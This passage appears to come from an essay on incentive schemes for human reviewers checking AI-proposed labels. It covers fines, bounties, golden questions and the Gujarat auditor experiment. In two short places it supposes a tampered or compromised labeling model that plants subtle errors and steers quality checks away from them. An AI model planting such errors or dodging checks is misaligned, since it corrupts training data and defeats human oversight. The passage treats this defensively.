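A bounty has to be even larger. Someone who checks everything gets through only 57 items an hour and catches about 2.86 errors, of which 0.286 fall in the audited tenth. If the vendor pays a bounty *B* only for those, the two strategies pay the same when

$5.71 + 0.286*B* = $36

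which makes the bounty about $106. It has to be more than six times the fine because a careful reviewer sees fewer than a sixth as many items in an hour, and so has far fewer chances to earn it.

Both schemes make checking pay as much as approving everything, but reviewers earn $5.71 an hour under the fine and $36 an hour under the bounty. This is because the fine lowers the pay for approving everything, while the bounty raises the pay for checking, which then costs the vendor 63 cents per label.

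A vendor can cut the necessary bounty from $106 to $10.60 by verifying every flag instead of auditing a random tenth of all items. This also takes less auditing, because a careful reviewer flags only 5% of labels. But verifying flags doesn't find errors that nobody flagged, so a vendor that wants to fine reviewers for missed errors or measure its catch rate still has to audit some approvals.

### Bounties for skimming

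The assumption that quick approval finds no errors matters a great deal, because real reviewers notice some mistakes at a glance, and someone who works quickly sees far more of them.

Suppose a fast reviewer spots one error in five without a proper check and takes the usual minute to correct each one. They would review about 340 items an hour and catch 3.4 errors. The careful reviewer catches every error in the items they check, but checks fewer items and so catches only 2.86 errors an hour. The fast reviewer earns more from bounties as well as more per-item pay, so raising the bounty widens the gap. In this example, once fast reviewers catch more than about one error in six, no bounty can make full checking pay better.

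A fine avoids this problem, because the skimmer still misses four errors in five. The fine would have to rise from $16.80 to about $20.80. A vendor could also pay larger bounties for errors that are hard to see, but it would then have to decide which errors those are.

Full checking isn't always best for the vendor, either. If reviewers skim a very large batch and someone else checks the rest, bounties for obvious errors might be a cheap first pass. They are a poor choice when the important errors are subtle, and someone tampering with a labeling model would presumably choose subtle errors.

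### Removing per-item pay first

The fine and bounty are so large because they have to offset a pay gap of about $30 an hour. If the vendor pays by the hour with no cap or quota, that gap disappears, and the fine and bounty only have to offset the effort of checking.

Suppose reviewers would give up $2 an hour to approve labels and sit idle instead of checking them. Suppose also that the vendor would notice anyone who completed fewer than 57 items an hour, the pace of careful work. The necessary amounts are then much smaller:

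| | $0.10 per item | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly advantage of approving everything | $30.29 in pay | $2 in saved effort |
| Fine for a missed error, with 10% of items audited | $16.80 | $7 |
| Bounty for a caught error, with 10% of items audited | $106 | $7 |
| Bounty for a caught error, with every flag verified | $10.60 | $0.70 |

The figures in the per-item column don't include effort, which would raise them slightly. Under hourly pay, the fine falls by less than the bounty because reviewers have no reason to rush through 360 items and so risk fewer fines.

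The $2 figure is invented, and a tired reviewer might value the effort at much more. But even at $10 an hour, the bounty would be only $3.50 if every flag were verified. Hourly pay also solves the skimming problem, since a careless reviewer who completes the same 57 items as a careful one can't earn extra bounties by seeing more labels.

### When wrong flags are free

If a vendor rewards caught errors but doesn't penalize needless flags, reviewers will flag many correct labels. Suppose reviewers take 10 seconds per item because they only have to mark a label as wrong, not correct it. At $0.10 an item plus a $10.60 bounty per error, someone who flags all 360 items in an hour catches all 18 errors and earns about $227. The other 342 flags are wrong, and the vendor has to pay someone to check every flag.

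Charging reviewers for each wrong flag can keep them from flagging every label. At a 5% error rate, a reviewer who flags everything makes nineteen wrong flags for every bounty earned. If the bounty is $10.60, a charge of about 56 cents per wrong flag, one nineteenth of the bounty, cancels those earnings. The vendor has to charge more than that to make the reviewer lose money on the flags.

More generally, if *e* is the share of labels that are wrong, the charge *W* has to satisfy

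*W* > *B* × *e*/(1 − *e*)

A vendor therefore needs a rough idea of the error rate before it sets the charge for false flags. If 20% of labels on a new subject are wrong, the charge has to exceed a quarter of the bounty to stop reviewers from profiting by flagging everything. With a charge set for a 5% error rate, flagging everything would still be very profitable.

The charge also determines how suspicious a reviewer should be before speaking up. Someone who thinks a label has probability *q* of being wrong gains on average by flagging it when

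*q* > *W*/(*B* + *W*)

If the charge for a needless flag is one nineteenth of the bounty, reviewers should flag any label with more than a 5% chance of being wrong, which could still include a lot of good labels. If the charge equals the bounty, they should flag only labels that are more likely wrong than right. That would reduce needless flags, but a reviewer who is 40% sure of an error would not report it.

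If a missed error does much more harm than a wasted check, the vendor should set the charge closer to the lower end. An "unsure" button with no bounty and no charge would also help, as long as pressing it on every item doesn't count as finished work.

### Contracts based on golden questions

Bounties and fines require someone to establish the correct answer after the reviewer has responded. A vendor can avoid this by basing pay on gold items, whose correct answers are already known. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) worked out how to do this when people choose the better of two chatbot answers.

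The company in the model can't see how much effort an annotator puts in, so it estimates the annotator's commitment using only their answers to a set of golden questions. The estimate is the level of commitment that best explains those answers. Every annotator gets base pay, and those whose estimate passes a cutoff also get a bonus. Annotators know the rules in advance and choose the level of effort that best balances expected pay against work.

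Their main theorem is that a company can set the cutoff and the bonus so that the annotator chooses exactly the effort the company would want if it could watch them work. The contract still has a cost, because even a committed annotator can fail through bad luck. With *n* golden questions, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), and in the worst case no contract of this kind does better.

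The variance falls surprisingly slowly as golden questions are added. If the annotator's effort were fixed, extra questions would reduce the chance of a wrong verdict exponentially. But as the test becomes more precise, an annotator can relax until their work is only just above the cutoff, where luck still affects the verdict. Going from 25 golden questions to 100 would reduce the variance by a little more than half, if the formula holds for numbers that small.

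The theory assumes that annotators dislike risk, so the company has to pay them extra to accept the chance of an undeserved failure. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author, compares the pass-or-fail bonus with *linear pay*, which rises steadily with the share of checks passed. It measures how far each contract leaves the company from the ideal case in which it can see the quality of the work.

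For the bonus, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of checks. For linear pay, it shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so four times as many checks would cut it by about three quarters. No other contract improves on that rate. Linear pay spreads the effect of luck over many small amounts, while the bonus depends on a single cutoff. However, linear pay gives the company less precise control over the quality an annotator chooses, according to Liu, Cai and colleagues.

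### Which questions to use

The theory leads to two criteria for golden questions. The answer should be certain, because a wrong answer to a question on which people disagree doesn't show carelessness. The question should also look like all the others, because otherwise annotators could save their effort for the ones that affect their pay.

Liu, Cai and colleagues find such questions by using a reward model to pick the pairs where it is most confident about which answer people prefer. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. They recommend using a few tens to a hundred golden questions, and suggest that experts could filter the model's choices.

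These questions would need changes for pre-annotations, because gold items are more useful here when the proposed label is wrong, and a model is usually right about the pairs on which it is most confident. Liu, Cai and colleagues mention earlier work by Oleson and coauthors that made gold items by altering data people had already labeled. A vendor could replace some correct labels with believable wrong ones and check which reviewers notice. It should also avoid letting the labeling model choose the items, because a compromised model could steer the test away from the errors it planted.

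The same paper also cites research showing that annotators can collude to defeat gold items, which is presumably easier when the set is small and never changes.

### What the tests showed

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for online studies. Each person saw nine pairs of chatbot answers and chose the safer one in each pair. Two of the pairs were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction on which answer to choose.

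| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, people who passed | People who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Tells people what to choose | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The two groups differed by 11 points on the ordinary-looking questions and by 7 on the obvious ones. This fits the second criterion, but 11 points is less than one question out of seven, and the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show that the bonus made anybody more careful. A 2011 study by Harris may offer better evidence on that. The paper cites it as finding that rewards based on golden questions improved accuracy.

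Liu, Wang and colleagues looked for a way to monitor annotators without an answer key, since people can reasonably prefer different chatbot answers. They calculated that on three of four preference datasets, even an ideal expert test would require inspecting 100 to 500 of each person's labels to tell committed annotators from less committed ones reasonably well. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, that is 10% to 50% of a week's work.

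Their alternative is to show the annotator some pairs twice and check whether the answers match. In their calculations, this usually needed fewer checks than expert review, especially on pairs where people's preferences were nearly even. The researchers made this comparison without annotators, by combining the preference datasets with assumed values for pay, effort and the usefulness of the data.

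Both papers model a careless annotator as someone who guesses at random. This is a serious limitation for pre-annotations, because a careless reviewer can approve everything and be perfectly consistent, as long as the machine proposes the same label both times. In one calculation by Liu, Wang and colleagues, a fully committed annotator matches their own earlier answer 99% of the time, so the careless reviewer would score slightly higher. A vendor could detect this by changing the proposed label on the second showing, since a reviewer who approved both labels would contradict themselves.

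### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that changing inspectors' incentives can make their reports more honest comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the state's environmental regulator and studied 473 industrial plants that had to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution.

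Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type of plant. At the lower price, some auditors were probably writing down plausible numbers without measuring anything. Reporting a reading just below the legal limit was much like accepting a pre-annotation, because it took little effort and was unlikely to cause trouble.

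About half of the plants, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, averaging 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the rate but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
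- In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, the repeated readings showed that auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For soot and other fine particles, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the colleges reported 59%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

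Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. So the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms. Pollution itself also fell. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, mostly because the worst polluters had cut back.

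The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues say their sample was too small to test them separately, and some would probably have failed alone. For example, a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings.

The evidence on paying auditors for accuracy is weaker. When this pay began, reported pollution under the new audit system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend, with no similar jump at the other plants. But the researchers didn't assign the start date at random. Auditors also saw how the pay formula scored their first-year readings, and that feedback could have improved their work without the money.

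The gap between the best and worst pay was only 17,500 rupees, or 39% of the average fee, which is far smaller than a fine equal to the pay for 168 items. This may be partly because Gujarat allowed each audit team no more than 15 plants a year. An auditor who skipped the measurements saved money but couldn't use the time to audit hundreds more plants, while a reviewer paid per item has no such limit.

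Pollution auditors also had a customer who wanted a false report, while nobody usually pays a reviewer to approve a bad label. Vendors may be a closer comparison because they often measure the quality of their own work and report it to the client that pays them. A developer could copy the Gujarat system by sending a known share of finished items to checkers that the vendor neither chooses nor pays.

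### Fairness to reviewers

The $16.80 fine is based on the assumption that careful reviewers miss nothing. If they catch 70% of errors, they will pay about $1.46 an hour in fines, reducing their earnings from $5.80 to $4.34. If they catch only 31%, as workers did with the rule-based errors in the emissions experiment, they will earn about $2.50. Most of the fines in that case would be for not understanding a rule that the vendor may have explained badly.

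Auditors make mistakes too. If an auditor wrongly marked 1% of correct approvals as missed errors, a reviewer who missed nothing would lose about 91 cents an hour, or roughly a sixth of their pay. The case of one content moderator in Tampa, who got about two thirds of the errors marked against him overturned, suggests that real disputes can be much more common.

This is a good reason to limit penalties to labels with a clear right answer. Golden questions are both informative and fair because their answers are certain. If two experts disagree about a label, the vendor can use the case to improve its instructions without penalizing the reviewer.

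Bounties can't take away pay that someone has already earned, but they can make income very unstable. With a $106 bounty and a 10% audit, a careful reviewer would average $288 for an eight-hour day, but would earn only $46 on about one day in ten, when the audit included none of the errors they caught. The $10.60 bounty with every flag verified gives the same average and much steadier pay.

A reviewer's bounties also depend on how often the AI's labels are wrong. If the error rate fell from 5% to 2.5%, that $288 average would drop to about $171 for nearly the same amount of checking. The reviewer's own corrections might have helped train the better model. A vendor could raise the bounty as errors became rarer, or pay reviewers mostly by the hour.

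The Gujarat scheme handled some of this well. It paid the least accurate auditors a lower fee instead of fining them, and even that fee was above the average price under the old system. But it ranked auditors against each other, so a quarter of them would land in the bottom group even if everyone did good work. Those auditors could also lose money on an honest audit of a textile plant, since their fee of 35,000 rupees was less than the audit's estimated cost. A fixed standard would avoid the ranking problem, though the vendor would have to budget for everyone meeting it.

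Any scheme that deducts money for errors needs an appeal process. The reviewer should see the item, the auditor's answer and the rule behind it, and a second auditor should judge the case without knowing what the first decided. The vendor should not deduct anything until the second auditor has decided. It should also pay for time spent on a successful appeal, because a reviewer paid per item would otherwise lose money by disputing a small penalty, even when they are right.

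Appeals would cost the vendor money, especially if reviewers contested everything, as some moderators did. But the vendor would also learn from them which auditors are often wrong and which gold items have bad answers. If reviewers are fined for disagreeing with a bad gold answer, they will learn to repeat the mistake.
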